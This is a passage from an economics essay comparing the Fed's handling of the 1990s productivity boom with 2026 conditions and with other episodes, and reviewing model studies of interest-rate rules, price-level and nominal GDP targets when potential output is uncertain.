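Over shorter periods, luck mattered more. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation and Unemployment* lists falling oil prices in 1997 and 1998 and falling import prices from 1995 to 1998 among the temporary factors that may have held inflation down. The recession in Asia reduced demand for commodities, and financial crises drove investors towards safe American assets, which supported the dollar and made imports cheaper. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* adds that China's entry into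 world trade lowered the price of goods. Total consumer price inflation fell from above 3 percent in late 1996 to 1.7 percent at the end of 1997.

Employers' health care costs also grew more slowly, but Greenspan told the Senate in 1997 that he would be surprised if this mattered nearly as much as job insecurity. Two years later he told the FOMC that workers' fear of losing their jobs had, if anything, eased while pay growth had been flat or falling, so fear could not explain the slow pay growth. He now emphasised global competition, which stopped firms from raising prices, and the falling cost of technology. Prices of high-tech goods had been dropping about 4 percent a year in the early 1990s and were now dropping 17 or 18 percent a year. If those goods made up 3 percent of the economy, the faster decline would have taken about 0.4 percentage points off inflation.

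Oil prices rose in 2000 and total inflation went above 3 percent, so cheap energy had evidently been part of the reason inflation was so low in 1998. But core inflation remained contained in 2000, even though unemployment had been below 5 percent for more than two years. Productivity growth, which was still strong, is a better explanation for this than cheap energy.

### Whether rates should have risen sooner

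The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, argues that overly loose policy during the productivity boom made the investment surge less sustainable and contributed to the later housing bubble and financial crisis. Broaddus would have raised rates earlier, and the pace of spending growth in 1998 and early 1999 supports his position.

How loose policy was depends on r*. In the spring of 1999, with a policy rate of 4.75 percent and core inflation near 2 percent, the real policy rate was about 2.75 percent. That was about half a point too low if r* was 3.2 percent, and 1.25 points too low if it was 4 percent, the figure Gramlich used a year later.

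The forecasts that would have justified earlier rate increases were wrong for years. In October 1999, Meyer listed nine reasons why the staff expected inflation to rise, and conceded that his colleagues might answer, "Been there, done that!" If the FOMC had followed Broaddus in 1997, it would have slowed hiring to prevent a rise in inflation that did not come for more than two years. A slightly higher rate might not have restrained share prices either. Security analysts in 1998 expected profits to grow 13 or 14 percent a year for five years, and investors who believed that had little reason to sell over a quarter-point increase.

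The most convincing criticism is that the FOMC was slow to reverse the rate cuts it made in response to the 1998 crisis. By March 1999, the danger those cuts were meant to guard against was clearly fading and domestic demand was booming, so the FOMC could have begun raising rates without taking any view on productivity or the NAIRU. But starting three months earlier would probably have made little difference to inflation, and there is no good evidence that it would have prevented the bust. Gramlich's warning also raises the possibility that the FOMC started late and then raised rates too far.

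### The 1990s and 2026 compared

| Condition | 1990s | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | Core inflation fell from about 3% towards 2% | 4.1% in mid-2026 |
| Productivity growth per year | Rose from 1.9% to 3.1% | Rose from 1.1% to 2.5% |
| Investment and share prices | Boomed | Booming |
| Government finances | Improved | No longer improving |
| Trade | Expanded | Tariffs have raised costs |
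| Oil | Became cheaper in 1997 and 1998 | Jumped in price |

Productivity growth has picked up by about as much as it did in the 1990s. The comparison is rough because the 1990s figures cover only nonfinancial corporations. The later figures are the Chicago Fed's averages for 2011 to 2019 and 2023 to 2026. Investment and share prices are also similar to those of the late 1990s, and Musalem says that rising share prices are again helping to raise consumer spending.

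Most of the conditions that helped the Fed wait in 1996 are missing in 2026. The Fed could risk a small rise in inflation then because inflation was low and stable, but now it is already well above target and the public is more likely to expect it to stay high. Musalem says that the fiscal improvement and expanding trade of the 1990s are also absent or have reversed. Lower government borrowing let firms borrow more without pushing up r*, while expanding trade lowered prices and let imports meet some of the extra demand.

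Expectations also differ from those of 1996, when few people outside the technology industry were counting on a productivity surge. Axios reported in May 2026 that business leaders take AI's potential for granted more than they ever did that of 1990s technology, and that investment and share prices reflect this. That makes 1999 a closer comparison than 1996. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who complains that Kevin Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talk only about the "dovish 1995/96 version of Greenspan".

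The Overshoot points out that interest rates were higher in the 1990s than now, although inflation was lower and fiscal policy tighter. It concludes that repeating Greenspan's policy would mean large rate increases. The St. Louis Fed cautions against comparing real rates across decades, since estimates of the neutral real rate, r*, were generally higher in the 1990s. Even allowing for this, the 1990s do not support rate cuts now. If r* is now about 1 percent, the neutral policy rate is 5.1 percent with inflation at 4.1 percent. If the Fed disregarded part of the rise in energy prices and tariffs and treated underlying inflation as 3 percent, the neutral policy rate would be 4 percent. Both are above the actual rate, which was around 3.6 percent in March 2026.

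Greenspan's way of detecting excess demand may also be less reliable with AI. If AI displaces workers and raises unemployment while demand is outgrowing supply, the Fed will need other evidence, such as job vacancies and pay.

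## Other episodes: the 1920s, the 1970s, Japan in the 1980s and the United States after 2001

The productivity surge of the 1990s was real, and inflation stayed low while the Fed waited to be sure of it. Other episodes ended worse. In the 1970s, the Fed counted on productivity growth that had already slowed, and inflation rose above 10 percent. In the United States in the 1920s and Japan in the 1980s, consumer prices were stable while borrowing and asset prices rose sharply, and long slumps followed. After 2001, productivity surged while the Fed cut its rate to 1 percent, and a housing boom ended in a financial crisis.

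| Episode | Productivity or growth | Inflation | Policy rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1920s | Productivity rose rapidly | About zero | 3.5% in 1927, 6% by August 1929 |
| United States, 1970s | Productivity growth slowed | Over 4% in 1970, later above 10% | About 9% in early 1970, under 4% a year later |
| Japan, late 1980s | Output grew 7% in 1988 | Low and stable | 2.5% from February 1987 to May 1989 |
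| United States after 2001 | TFP grew about 2.25% in 2002 | Low | 1% from mid-2003 to mid-2004 |

### The 1970s: counting on growth that had ended

American output grew 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969, and government economists expected this to continue. In 1970 they raised their estimate of potential output growth from 4 to 4.3 percent. But productivity growth had already begun to slow, and output grew only 2.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1998. If potential output grows 2.8 percent a year and officials assume it grows 4.3 percent, their estimate of the output gap is wrong by 1.5 percentage points after one year and about 6 after four.

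They also believed that unemployment could fall to 4 percent without raising inflation. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that this rate was about 6 percent.

*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) compared the output gaps published at the time with revised figures. For 1969, the original figures put output about 2 percentage points lower relative to potential than the revised figures did, and by 1975 the difference was more than 10 points. As much as half of the 1975 error came from underestimating actual output, and the rest from overestimating potential. The Taylor rule gave interest rates close to those the Fed had set when Orphanides used the original figures, and much higher rates when he used the revised ones.

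Suppose r* is 2 percent, inflation is on target at 2 percent and output is at potential. The rule gives a policy rate of 4 percent. If the central bank wrongly thinks output is 6 percent below potential, it sets the rate at 1 percent. The real policy rate is then minus 1 percent, so people borrow and spend more than the economy can supply, and inflation rises. If the error lasts, inflation keeps rising until it reaches 8 percent. The rule then gives 2 + 8 + 3 − 3, or 10 percent, which brings the real policy rate back to 2 percent.

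The mistake affected how policymakers voted. In August 1970, with inflation still over 4 percent, the FOMC eased further, although it had been split six to six on whether to do so. One governor pointed out that the staff projected output would still be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential the following spring, which he thought unsatisfactory.

Outside experts would not have corrected the error, because researchers at the time largely agreed with the official estimates. The best warning was inflation, which accelerated in 1973 while output still seemed to be well below potential. The President's economic advisers then began to lower their estimate of potential growth, but didn't cut it to 3 percent until 1979. Greenspan saw the opposite in 1996, when inflation stayed low although the staff's models predicted it would rise. Inflation was harder to interpret in the 1970s because, as Musalem notes,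 officials blamed it on oil shocks and other causes outside their control.

Other economists blame the inflation on a belief that accepting higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment. Orphanides replies that Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman for most of the 1970s, and Herbert Stein, a member of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, had rejected this idea by the end of the 1960s. Stein later called the council's belief in a 4 percent natural rate of unemployment its "most serious error".

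This evidence shows that a reasonable rule would also have failed, but not that bad data caused all of the inflation. In 1976 the Fed set its rate about two percentage points above what the rule prescribed based on the published figures, so officials were not simply following those figures.

### Calm prices in the 1920s and in Japan

According to *Is price stability enough?* (White, 2006), prices in the United States were stable for most of the 1920s. Technology was advancing quickly, firms invested heavily, and consumers could buy far more on credit. Share and property prices soared. The Fed's main interest rate was then the discount rate, which it charges banks for loans. The New York Fed cut it to 3.5 percent in 1927, then raised it to 6 percent by August 1929 because officials worried about speculation in shares. The stock market crashed that October, and almost a third of American banks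 failed during the 1930s.

In the late 1980s, many people in Japan thought the country was entering a new era of growth. Shiratsuka reports in *The asset price bubble in Japan in the 1980s* that share prices in 1990 made sense only if national income, before adjusting for inflation, kept growing by about 8 percent a year. With inflation so low, that would have required implausibly fast real growth. The Bank of Japan held its discount rate at a post-war low for more than two years, partly because it feared that a higher rate would strengthen the yen. Share and land prices then collapsed. Growth averaged only about 1 percent a year from 1992 to 2004, and unemployment rose from 2 percent in 1989 to 5.5 percent in 2001.

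### How a productivity boom can hide financial excess

Claudio Borio and William White of the BIS argue in *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004) that this combination is no coincidence. They describe several ways a boom can hold inflation down while making the financial system more fragile. Productivity gains reduce costs, and they also attract foreign money, which strengthens the currency and makes imports cheaper.

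Rising asset prices can keep consumer prices low. A Japanese manufacturer in the 1980s might have earned much of its profit from trading shares, which would have let it charge less for its products. Employees whose shares are rising may not press for raises. A central bank that looks only at inflation over the next year or two will see no reason to raise interest rates, while banks lend more and more against property and shares that may lose half their value.

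Borio and White therefore base their warning signal directly on credit and share prices. It appears when credit, as a share of national income, is at least 4 percentage points above its trend and real share prices are at least 60 percent above theirs. In 20 industrial countries between 1974 and 1999, the signal came three to five years before almost three-quarters of 15 episodes of banking distress, and it was rarely a false alarm. Fifteen episodes are a small sample for such precise thresholds, but the signal did better than the output gap. It shows when a crisis is likely, but not whether a higher interest rate would prevent it.

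White also thinks a central bank could leave inflation low, or even let prices fall a little, when productivity rises. Suppose productivity and wages both grow 3 percent a year, so that unit labour costs are flat and prices are stable. To meet a 2 percent inflation target, the central bank would have to encourage enough extra spending to make wages grow 5 percent. Central banks already tolerate a brief rise in inflation after an oil shock, and White would treat a fall in inflation after a productivity gain the same way.

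He calls this benign deflation. Before the First World War, prices often fell gently while output grew strongly. The deflation of the 1930s was different because demand had collapsed. Employers could not easily cut wages, interest rates could not fall much below zero, and people had to repay fixed debts out of shrinking incomes. Falling prices would still be risky where households or firms have large debts, even if rising productivity caused the fall. The Fed does not face this choice in 2026, since inflation is well above its target.

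### Whether regulation should do the work

Many economists accept that credit booms are dangerous but would restrain them with regulation rather than higher interest rates. A regulator can require banks to hold more capital, or limit a mortgage to 80 percent of a home's price, without raising a factory's borrowing costs.

Japan gives this view some support. Shiratsuka's list of causes includes poor risk management by banks, deregulation and taxes that encouraged people to hold land, as well as low interest rates. Banks lent to property companies and took land as collateral, so the borrower's income and the value of the collateral fell together. He describes a simple stress test that could have predicted the scale of the bad loans of the 1990s using cautious assumptions about land prices and bankruptcies.

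Posen (2003), in *It Takes More Than a Bubble to Become Japan*, doubts that low rates cause such booms. He studied 15 rich countries from 1970 and found 38 periods of unusually fast growth in the money supply. Only 12 led to a boom in share prices within three years, and 12 to a boom in house prices. None of the ten or so periods in which the real policy rate stayed below 1 percent led to either. In Japan, one index of land prices rose 12.7 percent in the 1984 fiscal year, before the Bank of Japan started cutting rates in 1986.

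Posen's test of interest rates is weak for a productivity surge because it uses the same 1 percent threshold everywhere. If faster growth has raised r* to 4 percent, a real policy rate of 2 percent is very low, but Posen would not count it as low. His point about Japan's economy is more persuasive. With output growing 7 percent in 1988, the Bank of Japan had good reason to raise rates regardless of share or land prices. He also blames Japan's long stagnation mainly on later mistakes, including monetary policy that was too tight after the crash.

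Borio and White agree that regulation should be the first defence but think it isn't enough. Supervisors find it hard to tell how risk is building up across the whole system. If they restrict banks, borrowers can raise money from investors instead. And even if every bank survives, households and firms with too much debt will cut their spending.

A small rate increase may not deter optimistic investors, and one large enough to stop them could cause the recession it was meant to prevent. The Fed's increases in 1928 and 1929 did not stop share prices from rising until shortly before the crash. *New Monetary Policy Revolution*, a 2021 paper from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, says that warnings from the BIS about easy money after the 2008 crisis proved wrong because regulatory reform kept financial risks in check. But demand was weak in that period, so it provides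 little evidence about the effects of low rates during a boom.

### The United States after 2001

Productivity growth picked up again after the 2001 recession, but this time the Fed had cut its rate and kept it low. By January 2003 the real policy rate had been negative for months. Selgin, Beckworth and Bahadir (2015), in *The productivity gap*, argue that the Fed drew the wrong conclusion from the surge. In 2000 it had treated faster productivity growth as a reason to raise rates, but after the crash in technology shares it thought the same growth would keep low rates from causing inflation. In December 2003 David Stockton of the Fed's staff told the FOMC that it could keep the rate below its equilibrium level until late 2006 without inflation picking up.

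Selgin and colleagues estimate r* as 2 percent plus the amount by which expected TFP growth exceeds its long-run average. This puts r* near 3 percent in 2002, so the real policy rate, which was negative, was more than three points too low. Under their preferred rule, which targets growth in total spending, the policy rate would have been 3.5 percent in mid-2003 and about 6.5 percent by late 2004. They conclude that the low rate fed the housing boom. In March 2003, Dallas Fed president Bob McTeer told colleagues that a Texan had called low mortgage rates "nicotine to the housing industry".

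Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, gave one objection in a 2004 letter to Beckworth. He agreed that falling prices are less dangerous when rising productivity causes them, because real interest rates tend to be higher. But output was also below potential in 2003, which he thought justified the Fed's concern about deflation. With inflation at 1 percent, for the Taylor rule to give a policy rate of 1 percent, output would have had to be 5 percent below potential if r* was 3 percent, or 3 percent below if r* was 2 percent.

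The estimate of r* therefore matters a great deal, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. Selgin and colleagues assume that people base their expectations mostly on the latest year's TFP growth, and that r* rises by a full point for each extra point of expected growth. The cross-country estimates by Chow and colleagues suggest a rise of about half a point. r* also rises much less if people expect the gains to be brief. In January 2003, Fed estimates put TFP growth at 2.25 percent for the previous year but its lasting part at only 1.5 percent, and the surge had faded by about 2004.

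Their argument that rates were too low rests on more than productivity, since John Taylor's rule also called for higher rates in those years. The link to housing is less certain. Beckworth (2014) notes in *Inflation Targeting* that house prices and credit surged in most advanced economies, so American interest rates can't be the whole explanation. Regulators could also have done more. According to the Miami Herald's *Greenspan playbook to get a replay under Warsh*, Greenspan's trust in financial markets led him to downplay signs of a housing bubble, and Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, shares that trust.

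### Believing in a false surge or missing a real one

Shiratsuka compares a central bank's problem to a statistical test, in which the bank can reject a real "new economy" or accept a false one. In the Taylor rule, the two mistakes are the same size at first. Suppose r* and the inflation target are both 2 percent. If the bank overestimates potential output by 4 percent, it sets its rate two points too low, and inflation eventually settles at 6 percent. If it underestimates potential output by 4 percent, it sets its rate two points too high, and inflation eventually settles at minus 2 percent.

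Believing in a false productivity surge is harder to undo than missing a real one. A central bank that has missed a real surge sees inflation fall and can cut its rate, which borrowers and job seekers will welcome. Until then, people who could have had jobs stay out of work. A central bank that has believed in a false surge has to raise rates while the public is losing confidence in the bank. After the 1970s, bringing inflation down took a severe recession, and interest rates stayed high long after inflation had started to fall because the public doubted that it would stay down.

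Missing a productivity surge does more harm if the central bank takes years to notice it. At minus 2 percent inflation, the rule in this example gives a policy rate of zero, which leaves almost no room to cut rates in a recession. Oil shocks and tariffs can delay the bank's discovery of the surge by keeping inflation up while productivity growth pushes it down.

Which mistake is worse therefore depends on where inflation starts. If inflation is at 4 percent, setting interest rates too high would at first bring it closer to the target, while setting them too low would push it further away. If inflation is at 1 percent, the bank would have more reason to worry about missing a real surge.

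## Model tests: interest-rate rules when the productivity trend is unknown

Officials misjudged the growth of potential output in both the 1970s and the 1990s, so it matters which interest-rate rules do the least harm when estimates of that growth are wrong. In economic models, a Taylor rule does badly because it responds directly to the estimate. Rules that respond to changes in unemployment, to the price level or to total spending avoid much of the damage. But the rule that does best in most of these tests could perform very poorly if AI displaces workers.

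### Mistaking new capacity for extra demand

When output grows unusually fast, a central bank can't tell at first whether the economy can produce more or people are simply spending more. Cukierman and Lippi (2001), in *Endogenous Monetary Policy with Unobserved Potential Output*, work out what the bank should infer. The bank in their model knows how much its own interest rate has held output back, and can allow for that. What remains is a sum:

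adjusted output = potential output + demand shock

The bank can observe output, but not how much of it reflects potential output and how much reflects demand. Inflation provides a second but unclear clue, because it also depends on cost shocks such as a jump in the price of oil. Economists call separating the two parts a filtering problem. In the model, changes in potential output are permanent and demand shocks fade, so the longer output stays high, the more of the rise the bank should attribute to potential.

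Suppose potential output rises by 2 percent and nothing else changes. The bank credits a share a of the rise to potential at first. After n more periods it has recognised this much:

share recognised = 1 − (1 − a) × κⁿ

κ (kappa) is between 0 and 1, and a larger κ means slower learning. If a is 0.4 and κ is 0.7, numbers chosen only for illustration, the bank recognises 40 percent of the rise at first, then 58, 71 and 79 percent. It initially mistakes 1.2 points of the 2 percent rise for excess demand, so it sets its interest rate too high. After a fall in potential output, the same slow learning makes policy too loose.

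This result requires demand shocks to last long enough. A bank that underestimates potential output makes two errors. It overestimates demand, which pushes it towards a higher rate. Because inflation hasn't risen to match, it also wrongly infers a chance fall in costs, which pushes it towards a lower rate. It would cut its rate if it expected the extra demand to disappear and the fall in costs to last. Cukierman and Lippi consider that case less likely, especially for a bank that cares about output as well as inflation.

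The central bank in this model makes the best possible use of its information, but it still errs in the same direction for several periods. A series of errors in one direction, like the Fed's in the 1970s, therefore doesn't prove that officials were careless.

Households and firms have to learn about the trend too. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams (2007), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that a filter of this kind closely matches how economists revised their long-run productivity forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s. They also added slow learning to a model economy. In the model, if everyone recognises a rise in trend growth immediately, long-term interest rates rise, and employment and investment drop sharply. If people learn gradually, employment and investment boom while long-term rates creep up, which is much more like what happened in the 1990s.

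Cukierman and Lippi conclude that a central bank should still use its estimate of potential output, even if it is noisy, unless demand shocks are so large that the data contain no information about potential output. But the central bank in their model knows how large each kind of shock usually is. A real central bank doesn't know this for a technology as new as AI, so it may give its estimate too much weight.

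### Rules that do without the estimate

*Taylor-Type Rules and Total Factor Productivity* (Gavin, Keen and Pakko, 2012) tests what happens when a central bank misses a productivity surge completely. In its New Keynesian model, TFP growth rises from 0.4 to 0.5 percent a quarter and then drifts back, losing half of the increase in about a year. Productivity ends up permanently 0.6 percent higher, but the bank keeps measuring the output gap against the old path.

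Under a Taylor rule, inflation falls and keeps falling as the measured output gap widens. The rule's response to that gap causes the decline. When Gavin and colleagues removed the gap from the rule, so that the bank responded only to inflation, inflation rose slightly because the surge had raised r* and the rule did not adjust for the increase.

They also tried two replacements. One rule responds to output growth instead of the output gap, and the other responds to how far the price level is from a steadily rising path. They simulated five years of random productivity shocks 1,000 times. The Taylor rule produced the most unstable output and, after the first year, the most unstable inflation. The price-level rule kept inflation steadiest, and the growth rule kept output steadiest. The simulations contain no demand shocks, so they leave out the situation in which a Taylor rule is most useful.

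Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, tested rules against a fuller set of shocks. They estimated a model of the American economy for 1969 to 2002, and allowed the central bank to misjudge both r* and the NAIRU. Their preferred rule uses neither:

new policy rate = last quarter's rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × change in unemployment

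If inflation is one point above target and unemployment has fallen by 0.1 points over the quarter, the bank raises its rate by about 0.95 points. If inflation is on target and unemployment is steady, whether at 4 percent or 6 percent, it leaves the rate unchanged.

The table shows how far inflation typically strays from target under different rules (its standard deviation, in percentage points). Moderate errors are those the bank would make with the right statistical model of r* and the NAIRU. Large errors are three times that size.

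| Rule | No errors | Moderate errors | Large errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor rule | 2.1 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Taylor rule tuned for no errors | 2.1 | 7.2 | 20.2 |
| Taylor rule tuned for moderate errors | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Change-based rule | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A central bank that trusts its estimates does worst when they are wrong. The rule tuned on the assumption that estimates contain no errors responds very strongly to unemployment and only weakly to inflation. Janet Yellen showed the danger of this in a comment published with the paper. If a bank overestimates the NAIRU by one percentage point, inflation eventually settles 2 points below target under the ordinary Taylor rule, but 12 points below under the rule that assumes no errors.

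The bank can avoid this and still use the NAIRU. The rule tuned for moderate errors does so, but responds about a third as strongly to unemployment and more than four times as strongly to inflation. Orphanides and Williams found that overestimating the errors does little harm, while underestimating them can do a great deal. A bank that is unsure how good its estimates are should therefore assume that they are worse than it thinks.

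They also simulated a 1990s-like episode in which the NAIRU falls by 1.5 points over two and a half years and officials notice only slowly. Under a Taylor rule that adjusts the rate gradually and is tuned on the assumption that officials make no errors, inflation falls by almost 6 percentage points. The change-based rule comes closer to what actually happened, with lower unemployment and fairly steady inflation.

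Yellen found that last comparison puzzling, because unemployment fell for most of 1994 to 1999 and the change-based rule would have raised the policy rate each time it fell. She calculated that the rule would have taken the rate above 10 percent by 1996. She admitted that this was a little unfair, since the economy would have slowed and the rule would then have stopped raising the rate. But policy would still have been tighter than it was, with fewer jobs and lower inflation.

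Yellen had found the Taylor rule useful in the winter of 1994 and 1995. The FOMC kept raising its rate while it waited for signs of a slowdown, although interest rates take a long time to affect the economy. In December, financial markets expected the rate to reach about 8 percent, but the Taylor rule suggested that about 6 percent was enough. Signs of a slowdown appeared when the rate reached 6 percent.

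The success of the change-based rule also depends on how people form expectations. The rule did much worse in a model where people project past inflation forward. There, it beat a rule designed on the assumption of no errors only when the errors were three times the moderate size. A small rate increase restrains spending right away if people look ahead and expect it to last. If they don't look ahead, the bank has to wait for each increase to work, and may raise the rate too far in the meantime.

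### Why optimism did little harm in the 1990s

Under the change-based rule, if r* and unemployment end up where they started, the policy rate can return to normal only after periods of inflation above target have balanced periods below it. The rule therefore tends to bring prices back to a path that rises 2 percent a year.

Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2006), in *Monetary Policy When Potential Output Is Uncertain*, argue that a similar promise explains why fears of inflation didn't push up prices in the late 1990s. Greenspan set policy on the expectation that productivity would grow faster, but professional forecasters did not expect this. From 1996 to 1999, growth exceeded their consensus forecast by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points each year. Without such a promise, people who thought the Fed was too optimistic should have expected inflation, and firms should have raised prices in anticipation.

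They describe the central bank's attitude to past mistakes with one number, δ (delta):

price gap now = δ × last quarter's price gap + (inflation − target)

The price gap is how far prices are above the bank's target path. Suppose prices overshoot by 1 percent. If δ is 0, the bank disregards the overshoot and only tries to return inflation to target, which is an inflation target. If δ is 1, the whole overshoot stays in the gap until below-target inflation removes it, which is a strict price-level target. If δ is 0.9, the bank disregards a tenth of the remaining gap each quarter.

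They put this into a New Keynesian model with a Taylor rule that can respond to both inflation and the price gap. The public can't tell a rise in potential output from a temporary fall in costs, so it uses a filter like the one described earlier. The central bank is more optimistic, and both sides know they disagree. In the main simulation, potential output rises by 1 percent. The bank believes this immediately, but the public doesn't. The table gives the first-quarter effects and the final effect on prices, in percent.

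| | Inflation target | δ = 0.9 | Strict price-level target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | 0.4 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Policy rate | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Output | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Prices in the long run | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0 |

With an inflation target, the bank has to raise its rate by more and still gets more inflation, even though its optimism is correct. A restaurant owner who thinks the bank is making a mistake expects her suppliers to charge more and nothing to bring those prices back down, so she raises her own prices. If she expects the bank to reverse the mistake, she has much less reason to raise them. Few firms then raise their prices, so the bank can let output grow without having much inflation to reverse later, even if it turns out to be wrong.

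A price-level target also does better on a broader measure, which adds up the squared swings in inflation and the output gap. The total is up to 66 percent lower than with an inflation target. But the advantage shrinks as more people base their expectations only on past inflation, because promises about future policy don't influence them. If enough people do this, an inflation target is better.

The Fed never announced a price-level target, so Gorodnichenko and Shapiro looked for evidence of one by estimating the rule that best fits its interest rates in two periods. For 1955 to 1979, δ is 0.36, which means only 2 percent of an overshoot still counts after a year, and the policy rate hardly responds to the price gap. For 1982 to 2003, δ is 0.81, so more than 40 percent still counts after a year, and the response is about nine times as strong.

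Their second test uses surprises in monthly consumer price index (CPI) announcements, measured as the announced inflation rate minus the median forecast published the Friday before. From 1982 to 2003, a surprise rise of 0.1 percent was followed by a fall of 0.08 percent in the price level within about a year, relative to where it would otherwise have been. A central bank that reverses most of its misses would produce this pattern. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro acknowledge that the pattern would also appear if some surprises were measurement errors that later figures corrected.

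They also counted words in 24 of Greenspan's speeches and papers, where terms such as "price stability" appeared about twice as often as terms for inflation. Ben Bernanke and the economist Alan Blinder, who also served at the Fed, talked more about inflation. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a speaker can say "price stability" and mean low inflation.

The Fed's response to unexpectedly low inflation in the 1990s counts against their account. When inflation fell from about 3 percent towards 2, the Fed tried to keep it at the lower rate, whereas a bank with a price-level target would have treated the fall as a shortfall to make up later. But the public may have expected the Fed to reverse only mistakes that raised prices, and that expectation would have been enough to restrain firms that thought the Fed was too optimistic.

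Laurence Ball and Robert Tchaidze offer a simpler explanation in *The Fed and the New Economy* (2002). According to Yellen's comment on Orphanides and Williams, they estimated how the Fed had responded to inflation and unemployment before 1996, then used that pattern to predict its later decisions. By early 1997 the actual rate was falling increasingly below the predicted one. But forecasters were also lowering their estimates of the NAIRU, and when Ball and Tchaidze included those estimates, the Fed's behaviour looked consistent with its earlier pattern. The median estimate in one survey of forecasters fell from 5.65 percent in 1996 to 4.5 percent in 2000. In the version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment, a fall of that size lowers the prescribed policy rate by 1.15 percentage points.

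Both explanations could be partly right, because one is about why the Fed kept its rate low and the other is mainly about why inflation did not rise as a result. Ball and Tchaidze's explanation fits the record of the FOMC's debates better, since members argued repeatedly about the NAIRU and seldom about returning prices to a path.

Neither gives much support to a similar bet on AI. After the inflation of 2021 and 2022, the Fed brought inflation down but did not return prices to their earlier path, so firms have little reason to expect it to restore that path next time. If officials lower their estimate of the NAIRU because AI is raising productivity, they may be adjusting it in the wrong direction, since displacement of workers would raise the NAIRU.

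### Targets for spending, prices and wages

A more radical answer is to replace the inflation target with a target for nominal GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, in current dollars. Nominal GDP growth is roughly real growth plus inflation, and a central bank that targets it doesn't need to know how that growth will divide between the two.

In 1999, Trehan recommended paying more attention to nominal GDP for this reason. Suppose the bank aims for nominal GDP growth of 5 percent a year and the labour force grows by 1 percent. If productivity grows by 4 percent, output grows by 5 percent and inflation is zero. If the surge fades and productivity growth returns to 1 percent, output grows by 2 percent and inflation is 3 percent. The bank can be wrong about productivity growth by 3 percentage points without causing deflation or high inflation.

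The target also helps when households spend more because they expect AI to make them richer. Their spending makes nominal GDP grow faster, whether firms respond by producing more or by raising prices, so the bank has a reason to raise its rate before it knows how much capacity has grown.

An inflation target can have the opposite effect, since it makes the bank add demand when productivity lowers inflation. Central banks avoid some of this by giving themselves a few years to return to target, but they must then judge whether demand or supply has moved inflation. Beckworth thinks the Fed judged badly in September 2008, when it left its rate unchanged because of inflation while the economy was contracting sharply.

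George Selgin goes further in *Less Than Zero* (1997), proposing that central banks let prices fall as productivity rises. If productivity grows 2 percent a year, prices fall 2 percent, and average pay stays about the same in dollars but buys more. Selgin argues that this requires fewer prices to change.

Suppose an economy has ten equally large industries, and AI halves the cost of producing legal documents without affecting the other nine. If wages stay the same, law firms cut their prices by half, the other industries don't have to change theirs, and the average price falls by about 5 percent. To prevent that fall, the central bank would have to encourage enough spending to raise wages and prices in the other nine industries by about 5 percent.

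Daniele Caratelli and Basil Halperin built this idea into a formal model in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (2023). Menu costs are the costs of changing a price, such as reprinting a catalogue. When a shock hits one industry, a central bank that stabilises inflation makes firms in other industries change their prices too. In their baseline case, the best policy stabilises nominal wages (wages in dollars) and lets inflation fall when productivity rises. This differs from the standard New Keynesian result that stable prices are best, because the standard model lets firms change prices only at random times.

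How well the argument applies to AI depends on how unevenly AI raises productivity. If it raised productivity by the same amount in all ten industries, every firm would have to cut its prices under a stable-wage target, but none would have to change them under a stable-price target. Average wages would also be a misleading target while AI is displacing workers. If a firm with five clerks on $20 an hour and five engineers on $60 replaces the clerks, its average wage rises from $40 to $60 even though nobody got a raise. A central bank that mistook this for wage growth would raise interest rates as the clerks lost their jobs.

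### Debts and the floor under interest rates

Falling prices worry economists partly because debts are fixed in dollars. Suppose a couple earn $60,000 a year and owe $300,000, five times their income. If their pay grows 3 percent a year, the debt will be less than four times their income after ten years, even if they repay none of it. If falling prices keep their pay flat, the debt will still be five times their income.

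Their pay does buy more each year, and a lender that expected prices to fall could have charged a lower interest rate. The harm comes from surprise, so switching to such a target would be hardest on people who had already borrowed. It would also hurt workers whose pay falls because AI does part of their job, since they would not share in the gains that are lowering prices.

The other worry is the lower bound on interest rates. If prices fall 2 percent a year and r* is 1 percent, the neutral policy rate is minus 1 percent, which a central bank can hardly reach even in normal times.

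Faster productivity growth may ease the problem by raising r*, but it probably won't remove it. The cross-country estimates discussed earlier suggest that an extra point of growth raises r* by about half a point. If it also lowers inflation by a full point, the neutral policy rate falls by about half a point. The problem is milder under a nominal GDP target because inflation usually stays above zero.

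A price-level target has an advantage in a slump. If inflation falls short, people know that the bank will aim for more than 2 percent later, which lowers real interest rates even when the policy rate is at zero. Its main difficulty comes after prices have risen too much. If inflation runs at 4.1 percent for a year, prices end up about 2 percent above a path that rises 2 percent a year. Returning to the path within two years would require inflation of about 1 percent. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro note that because the path rises, the bank can make such a correction without outright deflation. The correction could still eliminate many jobs. If oil and tariffs had caused the overshoot, the bank would have avoided those losses by looking through the price increases.

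Nominal GDP targets also have a practical drawback because the figures arrive late and statisticians revise them. Gavin and colleagues compared successive estimates of real output growth over the same two-year periods and found that the estimates typically differed by about one percentage point. That difference is as large as the productivity surge in the example below.

### One surge and one false alarm under three rules

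Suppose trend growth has been 2 percent a year, r* is 1 percent and inflation is on target at 2 percent. Then trend growth rises to 3 percent and r* to 1.5 percent. The central bank notices neither. Consider three rules:

- The Taylor rule uses the old estimates of potential output and r*.
- The change-based rule is the one Orphanides and Williams proposed.
- The nominal GDP rule keeps adjusting the policy rate until nominal GDP grows 4 percent a year, which is the old trend plus 2 percent inflation.

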